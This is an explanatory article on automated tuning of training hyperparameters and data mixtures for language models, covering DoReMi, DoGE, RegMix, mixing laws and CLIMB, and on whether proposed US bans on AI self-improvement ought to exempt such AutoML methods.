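# Automated search over data mixtures and training recipes, and exemptions for AutoML in bans on AI self-improvement

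## Training choices, automated tuning and the case for exempting it

Automated search over training recipes uses software to choose the data and settings for training a machine-learning model. The software tries candidates, scores the resulting models, and keeps whatever scored best. Engineers have long used this method for small choices, such as the learning rate, which sets how large a step a model takes in each update. They now also use it to choose the training data for large language models. In 2026, members of the US Congress proposed bans on AI systems that improve themselves. Such bans raise the question of whether to exempt routine automated tuning, and how much else an exemption would allow.

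### What people decide before training starts

A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers inside it, called weights or parameters. Pretraining, the costliest stage of building one, sets those numbers through practice at prediction. The model receives a stretch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training software then computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69; a probability of one tenth gives about 2.30. After each batch of text the software shifts every weight slightly, in the direction that would have lowered the loss:

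new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The gradient measures how the loss changes with a small change in each weight. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. Training wastes computation if the rate is too low, and the loss fluctuates or rises if it is too high. Practical optimizers, the algorithms that carry out these updates, refine the formula, but they all need a learning rate.

Someone has to pick that rate before the run begins, along with many other settings. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six open models and gives an unusually full account of these choices. The largest model has about 375 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active for any one token. To pretrain it, the team chose 61 layers, a batch of about 34 million tokens between updates, a peak learning rate of 0.00014, a weight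 decay (a steady pull of the weights toward zero) of 0.073, and a run of 15.1 trillion tokens. The team also had to choose the text, a mix of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual material that included about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text.

Each named part of such a corpus is a domain, and the data mixture is the share of training text that comes from each domain. A mixture might be 60 percent web text, 25 percent code and 15 percent books. These shares are often called domain weights or data weights, and they are different from the weights inside the model.

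Mixtures and settings also change as training goes on. The K2 Team switched its largest model to an updated mixture after about 7 trillion tokens, then continued with roughly 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully curated text while extending the length of document the model could handle. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a similar change, from 14.6 trillion tokens of broad text to 3 trillion that lean toward code and denser material. In the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the learning rate stays at its maximum during the general-knowledge stage and starts to fall when training moves on to advanced knowledge and reasoning. The training recipe is the full set of choices about data selection, mixture, order, optimizer, settings and stages.

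A hyperparameter is a setting of this sort, as opposed to the weights that training adjusts. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) defines hyperparameters as configuration variables that control the behavior of machine-learning algorithms. *Hyperparameter Search in Machine Learning* (2015) describes them as things that "must be determined before training commences". Both definitions are broad enough to include major choices and settings that aren't numbers.

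### The search loop

All automated search over such choices follows the same loop. A proposer suggests a candidate, the software trains a model with it, the model receives a score, and the proposer suggests the next candidate. The loop ends when the budget runs out or the scores stop improving. The search space is the set of candidates the search can consider.

In a hypothetical search for a learning rate, an engineer enters five values. The software trains the same small model once with each value, on the same text, and records the loss on text the model has not seen.

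| Learning rate | Loss on unseen text |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 3.61 |
| 0.0003 | 3.34 |
| 0.001 | 3.19 |
| 0.003 | 3.27 |
| 0.01 | 5.80 |

The search returns 0.001. The proposer here is just a fixed list of five numbers, and those numbers are the whole search space. A more elaborate proposer would use the scores to suggest a sixth value, probably between 0.001 and 0.003.

Grid search, which tries every combination of listed values, quickly becomes impractical as the number of settings grows. Five values for each of six hyperparameters require 15,625 training runs. *Lecture Notes* (2019), a text on optimization for machine learning, lists the usual alternatives. Random search tries random combinations. Hyperband does the same but stops poor runs early, and Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next trial. Software that chooses settings, architectures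 or whole pipelines by trying candidates and scoring them is called AutoML, for automated machine learning. *Machine Learning in Python* (2020), a survey of tools, describes hyperparameter optimization algorithms as the core of AutoML.

In ordinary tuning, a cleverer proposer helps only a little. The same survey reports that Bayesian optimization beats random search consistently but only slightly, and that random search does better than Bayesian optimization if it runs for twice as long. *Lecture Notes* treats random search with a doubled budget as the baseline any new method should beat, and calls it hard to beat. Most of the thought in a conventional search therefore comes from the person who decided which settings to vary and over what range. This matters for the argument about exemptions because it stops being true once the proposer can write its own search space.

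The main obstacle to tuning large models is the expense of each trial. Developers can't afford to pretrain a 375-billion-parameter model nine times to compare nine learning rates, so they search with small models and apply the results to large ones. The K2 Team tested learning rates on models of several sizes and found that the best rate fell roughly with the inverse square root of the number of active parameters. The team's final settings roughly follow this rule. Its smallest model, with 0.88 billion parameters, trained at a rate of 0.0008. The largest uses about 27 times as many parameters per token, so under the rule its rate should be about 5.2 times lower, or 0.00015. The team used 0.00014.

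The evidence behind such decisions can be thin. To choose a batch size for the largest model, the K2 Team trained small models of three widths at two batch sizes each, keeping the best of nine learning rates for each combination. Halving the batch lowered the final training loss by 2.7 to 5.1 percent. On validation text, the gains were only 1.1 and 0.4 percent at two widths, and the smaller batch did slightly worse at the third. The team still halved the batch for the large model, which was probably reasonable because it had to settle on some batch size.

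### Why a ban would catch the loop

Suppose a legislature enacted a rule that no person may use an AI system to improve an AI system. Read literally, it covers the learning-rate search, because the small trial models are AI systems and their scores determine how the large model trains. A typed list of five numbers is not an AI system on any ordinary definition, but a proposer that uses Bayesian optimization also relies on machine learning, since it fits a model to data and uses it to suggest settings. A court might well read the rule more narrowly, but a developer facing penalties would not want to depend on that.

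The rule would also reach far beyond the companies that build the largest models. *Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021) points out that most machine-learning algorithms have hyperparameters that someone must choose with care. Automatic search is meant to replace a slow process of trial and error that others cannot easily reproduce. A hospital statistician who fits a model to predict readmissions is likely to run one of these searches, perhaps without thinking of it as a separate step. Exempting tuning is tempting because it is so common, it mostly yields modest gains, and examining each instance would take up nearly all of a regulator's time.

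Calling a five-value search "usually trivial" can be misleading, because it involves almost no invention but may have a large effect on the model. The 2021 review says that hyperparameters often affect performance considerably, and a badly chosen learning rate can ruin a run that cost millions of dollars. A better argument for exemption is that the search can find very little. A search over five learning rates can only return one of the five, and a person has already seen them all and thought them acceptable.

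A well-drafted ban also arguably needs no exemption. These proposals usually target recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, relates this process to AutoML but holds that repeated optimization does not by itself establish recursive improvement. The learning-rate search, for example, makes the large model train better but does not improve the search method, which is still a list of five numbers. A ban confined to systems that raise their own capacity for further improvement would therefore not cover the hospital statistician, even without an explicit exemption. However, drafters may not trust themselves or the courts to draw that line, and may prefer broad verbs followed by a list of exceptions.

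So far the exemption is only an option for drafters. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would cover systems able to modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), but the official summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, contains no exemption that names AutoML or tuning. Stan's (2026) account of Representative Ro Khanna's planned ban, *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act*, contains none either. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) also has no such exemption, though it would require disclosure and evaluation and would not prohibit any research.

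### One invented clause

The simplest exemption a drafter could write is a single sentence. The following one is invented, and no bill contains it:

> This prohibition does not apply to hyperparameter optimisation.

The learning-rate search plainly falls under it. So, it appears, does the choice of a data mixture. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, define a mixture as a list of weights k = (k₁, …, kₙ), none of them negative, that sum to one. In what they call static mixing, developers fix the list before training and keep it throughout. The aim is to find the list that leaves the trained model with the lowest loss on held-out text:

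k* = arg min L(θ(k))

Here θ(k) is the model trained on mixture k, and L is its loss. With the learning rate η in place of k, this describes the five-value search.

Some common methods reduce the whole mixture to one number. Temperature-based sampling, which developers of multilingual models use widely, raises each domain's original share to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If a corpus is 90 percent English and 10 percent Hindi, a temperature of 2 changes the shares to about 75 and 25 percent. T looks like an ordinary numeric setting, such as a learning rate, but it determines how much of the training data is Hindi.

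Researchers already describe mixture search as hyperparameter optimization. *ADMIRE-BayesOpt* (2025) proposes treating the selection of mixtures as "a black-box hyperparameter optimization problem". *Data Mixture Optimization* uses Bayesian optimization to choose the mixture, the size of the trial model and the length of its training together, and builds a simulator from 472 pretraining runs to test such methods. A lawyer arguing that mixture search counts as hyperparameter optimization would easily find expert support.

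Yet the data mixture matters more than the step size. *ADMIRE-BayesOpt* describes its effect on performance as outsized, and Chen and colleagues warn that a mixture with too much narrow or biased material may complicate later work on a model's safety. A legislator who voted for the exemption with a few numerical settings in mind might be surprised to learn that it also covered the choice of training data.

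If an exemption covers the data mixture, it could also extend to other training choices. The number of layers is a setting fixed in advance, and the survey by Franceschi and colleagues treats the automated search for architectures as a neighboring field. The point at which one training stage gives way to the next is also a setting, and so is the score below which a filter discards a document. The K2 Team's pipeline for synthetic programming exercises is a harder case. It has an AI model write the exercises, with controls for difficulty, framing, subject area and much else that together allow 50.3 million configurations. The team varied these controls for diversity. Suppose it had instead used a search that trained a small model on each batch of exercises and kept the best configuration. That search would formally have been tuning, but it would in effect have been working out what one AI system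 should teach another.

Chen and colleagues also describe dynamic mixing, in which the weights change during training in response to signals such as the loss. A strict reader could object that these weights are not hyperparameters, because nobody set them before training began. But the rule for changing them existed beforehand, and a developer could claim that the rule is the hyperparameter.

The same approach works for a computer program. Someone can write a program that selects training documents, fix it before the run, train a model on what it selects, and score the result. AI agents now write such programs, and whole training recipes, without a person having listed the possibilities in advance. This open-ended search follows the same loop as the learning-rate example, and the invented clause doesn't restrict who or what may act as the proposer, or how large the search space may be. The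 drafter has to work out whether a sentence meant for five learning rates would also permit an AI system to design its successor's training and, if so, what further wording could allow the first and exclude the second.

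## DoReMi: a small model sets the data weights during its own training

The learning-rate search trained five models and compared their scores. That approach is impractical for a data mixture, because a corpus with 22 domains has 21 shares to set independently. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) obtained a whole mixture from two small training runs. The method, Domain Reweighting with Minimax Optimization, trains a small proxy model that stands in for a larger target model, and adjusts the domain weights at every step of the proxy's training. The target model then trains on the resulting mixture.

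Until then, developers had mostly relied on intuition or on very large numbers of trial runs. The default weights for The Pile, an 800-gigabyte public corpus with 22 domains, came from rules of thumb. The weights for GLaM, a Google language model, were tuned on downstream tests such as question answering. According to Xie and colleagues, such tuning can require training thousands of models, and the mixture may fit the chosen tasks too closely.

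### Excess loss

DoReMi starts by training a reference model in the ordinary way, on default or uniform weights. In the main experiments this model had 280 million parameters. Its losses give a rough measure of how predictable each domain is for a model of that size. A proxy of the same size then starts from scratch, and the algorithm compares the two models on the same text:

excess loss = proxy's loss − reference model's loss

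Weighting domains by the proxy's raw loss would waste training on text that stays hard to predict however much of it a model sees. The reference model also does badly on such text, so the excess loss there is small. It is small on very easy text too, because both models have low loss. The excess loss is large on text that the reference model has learned to predict but the proxy has not yet learned to.

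Xie and colleagues checked that both terms of the subtraction matter. They trained 280-million-parameter models on The Pile and compared log-perplexity, the average loss per token. The default weights gave 2.32 and DoReMi gave 2.13. Weights based only on the proxy's loss gave 2.62, and weights that favored the data on which the reference model had the lowest loss gave 4.18.

### The objective and the weight update

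The proxy trains with Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization), a method that aims for good performance on the worst group of data instead of the average. Here the groups are domains and the objective is

min over θ, max over α: Σᵢ αᵢ [ℓᵢ(θ) − ℓᵢ(ref)]

where θ stands for the proxy's parameters, α for the domain weights, and ℓᵢ for a model's average loss on domain i. The maximization would put all the weight on the domain with the largest excess loss. The minimization changes the proxy to reduce the weighted total. Group DRO normally serves to produce a robust model, but DoReMi discards that model and keeps α.

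In practice, the algorithm alternates between small moves on each side. At every training step it does the following:

1. Draw a batch of text with equal shares from all domains.
2. Compute each domain's excess loss λᵢ, counting zero for any token that the proxy already predicts better than the reference model does.
3. Multiply each domain weight by the exponential of its excess loss, then rescale the weights to sum to one.
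4. Smooth the result by blending in a small uniform share.
5. Update the proxy, multiplying each domain's loss by its new weight.

The third and fourth steps together are

new αᵢ = (1 − c) × αᵢ exp(ηλᵢ) / Σⱼ αⱼ exp(ηλⱼ) + c/k

Here k is the number of domains, c is the smoothing constant, and η is the step size for the domain weights, separate from the learning rate. Xie and colleagues used η = 1 and c = 0.001 throughout and tuned them only a little.

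Suppose a corpus has three domains with equal weights, and the proxy is furthest behind on web text.

| | Web text | Code | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Excess loss | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Multiplier, exp(excess loss) | 1.649 | 1.221 | 1.000 |
| New weight, before smoothing | 0.426 | 0.316 | 0.258 |

The weight on books falls even though its multiplier is one, because the other two weights grew and all three must sum to one. Smoothing changes these figures by less than 0.0001. It matters more over a long run, because multiplication could never raise a weight that had reached zero.

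The weight updates compound. If the excess losses stayed the same, a second step would give weights of about 0.522, 0.286 and 0.192, and after ten steps web text would have about 95 percent of the weight. The proxy's learning normally prevents this, because a larger weight on web text makes the proxy learn more from it, so the proxy catches up there and the excess loss shrinks.

DoReMi returns the average of the weights over all steps, not the final values. For the first two steps of the example, the average is 0.474, 0.301 and 0.225. Averaging smooths out swings, but it also counts early steps as much as late ones. In the runs on The Pile, the weights moved quickly at first and settled after about 50,000 of 200,000 steps, so a much shorter run could produce a noticeably different mixture. The developers then resample the corpus in the averaged proportions and train the target model by the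 standard method.

### What the 2023 experiments found

The main experiment used 280-million-parameter reference and proxy models to set the data weights for a target model with 8 billion parameters, about 30 times larger. For comparison, Xie and colleagues trained a second 8-billion-parameter model on The Pile's default weights, with the same batch size and for the same 200,000 steps. They tested both models on five tasks, including trivia questions and reading comprehension, with one worked example in each prompt. Average accuracy was 26.6 percent with DoReMi's weights, compared with 20.0 percent with the default weights.

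The DoReMi model also reached the baseline's final accuracy in 75,000 steps, while the baseline needed 2.6 times as many. The search used 8 percent as much computation as training the target model. Including the search, the DoReMi model reached that accuracy with less than half the computation of the full baseline run.

DoReMi raised the share of Pile-CC, a collection of general web pages, from 11 to 61 percent, and cut the combined share of ArXiv papers and PubMed Central articles from 21 percent to less than 1 percent. It also reduced Wikipedia's share, yet accuracy on TriviaQA, whose questions draw on Wikipedia, rose from 24.6 to 34.9 percent.

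Log-perplexity improved on all 22 domains, including those that had lost most of their share. Xie and colleagues suggest that the most and least predictable domains need few examples, which leaves more training for domains in between, and that this training also improves predictions elsewhere. They illustrate this with three artificial domains built from three tokens. The first always produces the same token, the second produces the tokens with unequal probabilities, and the third produces them with equal probabilities. DoReMi gives these domains weights of 0.39, 0.61 and 0, respectively. A model that starts with uniform predictions has nothing to learn from the third domain, and DoReMi's weights lead to better predictions on all three than equal weights do. The example shows that such an improvement is possible, but not that the same mechanism explains the result on The Pile.

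On the eight-domain GLaM dataset, one round of DoReMi produced a model about as accurate as the baseline, which was trained on a uniform mixture. A second round used the first round's weights to train a new reference model. The resulting model matched the accuracy of one trained with weights that GLaM's developers had tuned on downstream tasks, including tasks in the evaluation, although DoReMi used no task data. The second-round mixture was 51 percent filtered web pages and 22 percent conversations, compared with 42 and 27 percent in the tuned mixture. A third round changed almost nothing.

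The size of the proxy made a large difference on The Pile:

| Proxy used to set the weights | Accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter model (%) | Average log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None (default weights) | 20.03 | 1.64 |
| 70 million parameters | 21.11 | 1.53 |
| 150 million | 22.51 | 1.52 |
| 280 million | 26.56 | 1.40 |
| 1 billion | 22.35 | 1.54 |

Every proxy helped, but only one size produced the 6.5-point gain. The others produced gains of between 1.1 and 2.5 points. A larger proxy was not always better, even though it resembled the target more closely. The billion-parameter proxy gave only 12 percent of the weight to Pile-CC and 33 percent to OpenWebText2, another web collection. It also had a higher loss than an ordinary model of its size. Xie and colleagues suspect that Group DRO works less well on larger proxies, and that several quite different mixtures may each be locally optimal.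 Whatever the cause, the weights depend on the proxy as well as the corpus.

### DoGE and later comparisons

*DoGE* (Fan, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2023) criticized that dependence within the year. It also criticized DoReMi's objective, because developers usually want low average loss across domains, whereas DoReMi pushes the proxy to keep up with a reference model that may be mediocre.

DoGE (Domain Reweighting with Generalization Estimation) needs one proxy and no reference model. For each domain j it computes

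Wⱼ = ⟨∇ℓⱼ, Σᵢ ∇ℓᵢ⟩

DoGE scores each domain by the inner product of its gradient with the sum of all the domains' gradients. The score is high when a training step on that domain would also reduce the loss on others, or when the proxy model still has much to learn from the domain itself. DoGE multiplies each domain's weight by an exponential of its score, rescales the weights, and averages them over training, much as DoReMi does. It can also set the weights for a target domain that is missing from the training data. When the target was Catalan and the training data was in five larger languages, DoGE favored French and Spanish.

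Fan and colleagues compared the methods on SlimPajama, a cleaned corpus with seven domains. They used proxies of 82 million parameters to set weights for models of 684 million. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, was 16.5 with uniform weights and 15.8 with DoGE. DoReMi gave 17.2 when its small models trained for 10,000 steps, which is worse than uniform, and 16.1 when they trained for 50,000. Its weights for the two lengths differed by an average of 0.08 per domain, a large shift given that the average weight is 0.14. DoGE's weights moved by less than 0.015 when the team changed the size of its proxy. Because DoGE was their own method, Fan and colleagues had an incentive to tune it more carefully than DoReMi, but the instability fits what the DoReMi experiments had already shown.

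DoReMi and DoGE did less well in a broader test. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of SlimPajama domains. DoReMi beat a uniform mixture on three of the six, and DoGE on one. On a combination of web text, code and Wikipedia, DoReMi's perplexity was 6.9 points worse than the uniform mixture's 41.6. None of the earlier methods tested beat the uniform mixture every time.

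*Aioli* also offers an explanation. The update rules in DoReMi and DoGE each rest on an assumption about how training on one domain changes the loss on another. DoReMi's rule assumes that training on a domain affects only that domain, so training on web text would not change the loss on books. DoGE estimates the cross-effects from gradients. *Aioli* measured the effects directly and found that the assumptions were often far from accurate, and that methods with worse estimates tended to perform worse. The paper's own method estimates the effects during the target model's training. It beat uniform weights in all six cases, though by only 0.27 points on average.

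At a somewhat larger scale, Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models*, trained billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. Weights proportional to each domain's size led to better task accuracy than DoReMi or DoGE weights. This isn't a full test of either method, because the team took both sets of weights from the DoGE experiments without rerunning the searches. Their more useful finding is that, across mixtures, average loss on the SlimPajama domains had a rank correlation of only 0.28 with accuracy on the test tasks, while loss on a separate set of task examples had a correlation of 0.84. A method that uses only domain losses, as DoReMi does by design, may therefore optimize its objective well and still produce a mixture that does little to improve task accuracy.

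Recent results are mixed. *DataFlex* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) implemented several methods in one codebase and found that DoReMi improved perplexity and scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, over the corpus's default proportions. Its main test used a model with 1.5 billion parameters. *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also found a modest gain from DoReMi on small GPT-2 models, although the paper's own method did better. *CAUSALMIX* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied DoReMi to fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a base model on examples of desired answers. DoReMi helped a small model with 100,000 examples, made almost no difference with 400,000, and did worse than equal weights on a larger model trained on long reasoning examples.

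| Comparison | Simple baseline | Baseline score (%) | DoReMi score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, 10,000-step search | Uniform | 50.6 | 49.8 |
| Fan and colleagues, 50,000-step search | Uniform | 50.6 | 51.5 |
| Belenki and colleagues | Proportional to size | 37.0 | 36.4 |
| Xu and colleagues | Uniform | 35.4 | 36.5 |
| Tang and colleagues, small model, 100,000 examples | Equal | 27.0 | 29.7 |
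| Tang and colleagues, larger model | Equal | 63.8 | 62.0 |

The scores are average task accuracies or benchmark scores on tasks that differ between studies, so only comparisons within a row mean much. No row shows a gain close to 6.5 points. This may be partly because these corpora have few domains. Xie and colleagues had already seen a smaller effect on GLaM's eight domains than on The Pile's 22. The Pile's default weights may also have been easy to improve on.

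Simple rules remain strong competitors. *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025) reports that UniMax, which samples domains evenly but caps how often any of them repeats, outperformed the data-mixing methods that came after it. *TANDEM* (2026) still uses DoReMi as a baseline, and its own method clearly outperforms the baselines only when training data is scarce. The 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues also notes that the whole proxy search must be run again if the target model's architecture, the training settings or the list of domains changes. RegMix and related methods are designed to avoid this by fitting a reusable predictor to the results of many small runs.

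### What people decided and what the proxy's training decided

People made most of the decisions in a DoReMi run. They divided the corpus into domains by source and chose the reference model's size and training mixture. They chose next-token loss as the measure of progress and decided that the domain furthest behind should gain the most weight. They also set the step size, the smoothing constant and the length of training. The losses of the two small models then determined the 22 domain weights.

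Like the trial models in the learning-rate search, the proxy is an AI system that affects another model's training, so a literal ban on using one AI system to improve another would cover it. But a ban on AI systems that design other AI systems probably would not cover this procedure, because the proxy does no planning. It outputs probabilities for the next token, has no information about the target model, and cannot propose a mixture. A fixed formula written by people turns its losses into weights.

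The 22 weights changed at every step of the proxy model's training. That training produced the values that the target model uses as an ordinary hyperparameter.

Unlike the five learning rates, DoReMi's mixture, with 61 percent Pile-CC and 0.4 percent arXiv papers, was not listed by anyone in advance. Human review is a weaker safeguard here, but it keeps much of its value because a developer can read the 22 weights before paying for the large run and knows what each one refers to. The search also cannot add a domain, write new text or change its own update rule. Repeating the search, as the team did on GLaM, uses the same procedure each time and improves the weights for only a round or two. Wen distinguishes this kind of repeated optimization from recursive self-improvement.

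Some newer methods automate more of the choice. At each pass through the data, the method of Xu and colleagues groups training examples by the gradients they produce in the model, then computes weights for those groups. These groups replace the categories people choose, such as books, code and web pages. A reviewer could object to a corpus with almost no scientific papers, but would find it much harder to judge the weight on a gradient-based group whose members may change on the next pass.

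## RegMix and its successors: predicting the best mixture from many small runs

DoReMi takes its mixture from a single proxy model, and a proxy of another size can give quite different weights. *RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) instead trains 512 much smaller models, each on its own fixed mixture, then fits a formula that predicts a model's loss from the mixture alone. The formula can score untested mixtures with very little computation. In their survey, Chen and colleagues call such methods prediction-based, to separate them from methods like DoReMi that adjust the weights while the proxy trains.

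### A regression with two domains

Suppose a corpus contains only web text and code, and a developer trains four small models on different mixtures of the two. The losses in this example are invented.

| Web text | Code | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 3.50 |
| 40% | 60% | 3.36 |
| 60% | 40% | 3.30 |
| 80% | 20% | 3.32 |

Regression means fitting a formula to such pairs of inputs and results. Let x be the share of web text, so that the share of code is 1 − x. The best-fitting straight line is

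loss = 3.52 − 0.3x

The line is lowest at x = 1, so a developer who trusted it would train on web text alone and expect a loss of 3.22. That advice comes from the shape of the formula, since a sloping line always has its minimum at one end. A curve fits better:

loss = 3.72 − 1.3x + x²

This curve fits all four losses exactly, which would almost never happen with real measurements. Its slope, −1.3 + 2x, is zero at x = 0.65, so the predicted best mixture is 65 percent web text and 35 percent code, with a loss of just under 3.30. The curve gives a loss of 3.42 for web text alone.

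None of the four models was trained on that mixture, and its predicted gain over the best of them is less than 0.003. An engineer could have guessed this from the table, but guessing gets much harder as domains are added. With 17 domains and shares in steps of ten percentage points, there are more than five million possible mixtures.

### RegMix at full scale

Liu and colleagues used the 17 domains of The Pile that were still available after copyright removals. Their search had five steps:

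1. Draw 512 random mixtures. The sampler takes account of how much text each domain has, so a tiny domain rarely gets a large share. Some draws put nearly all the weight on a few domains, and others spread it widely.
2. Train a model with 1 million parameters on each mixture for 1 billion tokens, and record its loss on held-out text from Pile-CC, the collection of general web pages.
3. Fit a regression that takes the 17 shares and returns a predicted loss.
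4. Generate a large number of new random mixtures and predict the loss of each. A million predictions take less than ten seconds of processor time.
5. Average the 100 mixtures with the lowest predicted losses, and train the target model on the result. The target had 1 billion parameters and trained on 25 billion tokens.

For the third step, RegMix compared a linear formula with LightGBM, a program that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. Each tree sorts mixtures by simple tests, such as whether the web share exceeds 40 percent, and each new tree corrects errors of the earlier ones. The sum can capture nonlinear effects and interactions that a linear formula misses.

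The method assumes that a mixture that beats another in small models will also beat it in large ones, even though the losses themselves differ. Liu and colleagues call this rank invariance. To test it, they trained 64 models of 1 billion parameters on mixtures they had not used to fit the regression. LightGBM's predicted ranking had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the actual ranking, where 1 would mean the two were identical. The linear formula reached 0.88. The number of small runs mattered more than their length. Predictions from 512 runs of 0.2 billion tokens were better than those from 128 runs of 0.8 billion, although the total number of tokens was the same.

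Results from the 64 large models indicate how much the mixture matters. Average accuracy across 13 benchmarks (12 according to an appendix to the paper) ranged from 43.7 to 47.9 percent. On LAMBADA, which tests prediction of the last word of a passage, accuracy ranged from 18.9 to 33.5 percent.

| Training mixture | Average accuracy on 14 benchmarks (%) | Computation for the search |
|---|---|---|
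| The Pile's default weights | 45.1 | None |
| DoReMi's weights | 46.8 | About ten times RegMix's |
| Pile-CC only | 46.8 | None |
| RegMix's weights | 47.3 | Just under 2% of the target's training |

The comparison with DoReMi is rough because Liu and colleagues rescaled its published weights from 22 domains to 17. The third row is a bigger problem for RegMix, because training on web pages alone came within half a point without any search. RegMix's own mixture was 87 percent Pile-CC.

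The 2 percent figure also excludes the computation used to choose the search's target. Liu and colleagues chose Pile-CC loss because, in the 64 large models, it tracked benchmark accuracy better than loss on any other domain did. Training those models took roughly 3,000 times as much computation as the search. A developer who relies on this finding doesn't have to repeat that training, but one with a different corpus or different goals might.

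Liu and colleagues were surprised that Wikipedia loss was not the best guide to benchmark performance, since many benchmarks draw on Wikipedia. They were also surprised that, in the linear fits, a larger share of PhilPapers, a collection of philosophy papers, seemed to lower the loss on every other domain. Yet the final mixture, which was chosen with LightGBM to lower loss on Pile-CC alone, contains essentially no PhilPapers data. Compared with the Pile's default weights, rescaled to the same domains, it raises Ubuntu IRC, a set of technical chat logs, from 0.9 to 6.4 percent and cuts Wikipedia from 11.7 to 1.6 percent. The regression does not explain either change.

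RegMix thus replaced human judgment about the shares. People still drew up the list of domains and decided which loss to minimize.

### Mixing laws that reach larger models and longer runs

RegMix's regression has no input for model size or length of training, so it relies on the ranking staying the same. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, proposed an explicit equation that can be combined with formulas for scale. Belenki and colleagues write the loss on domain i as

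Lᵢ = cᵢ + kᵢ exp(Σⱼ tᵢⱼ λⱼ)

where λⱼ is the share of domain j. The constant cᵢ is the part of the loss that stays whatever the mixture, and kᵢ sets the size of the rest. Each tᵢⱼ describes how text from domain j affects the loss on domain i. If t is −2 for code and 0 for books, moving ten percentage points from books to code multiplies the changeable part of the loss by exp(−0.2), or about 0.82. With 17 domains, there are 323 coefficients to fit.

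To predict loss at a larger scale, *Data Mixing Laws* combines this equation with two others, which predict how loss falls with more training steps and with model size. The developer uses these two to extrapolate from the small runs to the size and length of the target run, then fits the mixing law to the extrapolated losses. This requires training small models of several sizes on each mixture. *Chameleon* (2025) counts four model sizes and 20 mixtures, and estimates that its own method, which trains a single proxy, uses about a hundredth as much compute.

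Later laws are designed to avoid that expense. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) also criticizes the extra runs. Mixtures from its law gave higher benchmark accuracy than the baselines, with less computation, in models of up to 55 billion parameters (1.2 billion active per token). *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) compared its law with the exponential one, RegMix and two others, and its mixtures gave the lowest perplexity in all four experimental settings. That law has far fewer coefficients, and the paper reports that a version fitted on small models picks effective mixtures for larger ones. In each case, the team that ran the comparison had also proposed the winning law, so developers should probably treat the ranking of laws as unsettled.

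Liu and colleagues consider such equations useful but suspect that they miss some of the ways domains interact. When they plotted their small models' losses, only a few domains, such as DM Mathematics, showed a simple relation between the domain's share and the loss on it. This is a good objection to BiMix, which predicts each domain's loss from its own share alone, but a weaker one to the exponential law, which includes every share. Belenki and colleagues fitted several methods to 25 mixtures and tested them on 48 others. The exponential law and RegMix's decision trees ranked the mixtures by average loss equally well, with correlations of 0.92, and BiMix reached 0.86.

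Mixing laws replace the assumption of rank invariance with a measured trend, but someone has to choose the equation, and a bad choice can mislead, as the straight line did in the two-domain example. In *Aioli*, Chen and colleagues treat the assumptions behind DoReMi and DoGE as implicit mixing laws.

### CLIMB finds its own domains and repeats the search

These methods start from a corpus that is already divided into parts. The Pile comes with named parts, but the pages in a large web crawl are unlabeled. *CLIMB* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) automated the division. It used an embedding model to turn each document into a list of numbers, so that documents with similar meanings had similar lists. A standard clustering algorithm then sorted the documents into 1,000 groups.

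To filter out poor material, the team had Nemotron-340B, a large language model from NVIDIA, grade a million texts for overall quality, educational value, informational value and advertising. They trained small classifiers on these grades and used them to score the clusters. The team kept 240 clusters and merged similar ones, which in the main experiments left 21 clusters containing 800 billion tokens.

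The search over these clusters resembles RegMix with feedback. The team trained proxies on 64 random mixtures, fitted LightGBM to their benchmark scores, and drew the next 32 mixtures from those with the best predicted scores. They then refitted the regression with the new results and tested 16 more mixtures. The later runs focus on mixtures that look promising, whereas RegMix spreads all its runs over the whole space.

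In the main comparison, a model of about 1 billion parameters trained on each method's mixture for 40 billion tokens.

| Mixture | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random | 57.9 |
| DoReMi | 59.2 |
| RegMix | 59.4 |
| CLIMB | 60.4 |

All four models had already trained on 10 trillion tokens, so the table concerns a late stage of pretraining. Validation questions from three of the six benchmarks guided CLIMB's search, but accuracy also rose on the other three. Repeating the search over several rounds accounts for only part of the gain. With the same total number of proxies, two rounds gave 60.1 percent and three gave 60.4, while doubling the number of proxies gave 61.1.

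The team then applied the method to two existing web collections and released two corpora. ClimbLab holds 1.2 trillion tokens in 20 clusters, for others to experiment with. ClimbMix holds 400 billion tokens in the proportions that the search found. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-CLIMB Data Curation* now offers the procedure as a ready-made recipe that trains and tests 112 proxies to select one mixture.

With CLIMB, people no longer had to name the domains, but they still chose the benchmarks, the approximate number of clusters and the quality threshold. Grades from Nemotron, a language model, also helped determine which text a later model could train on.

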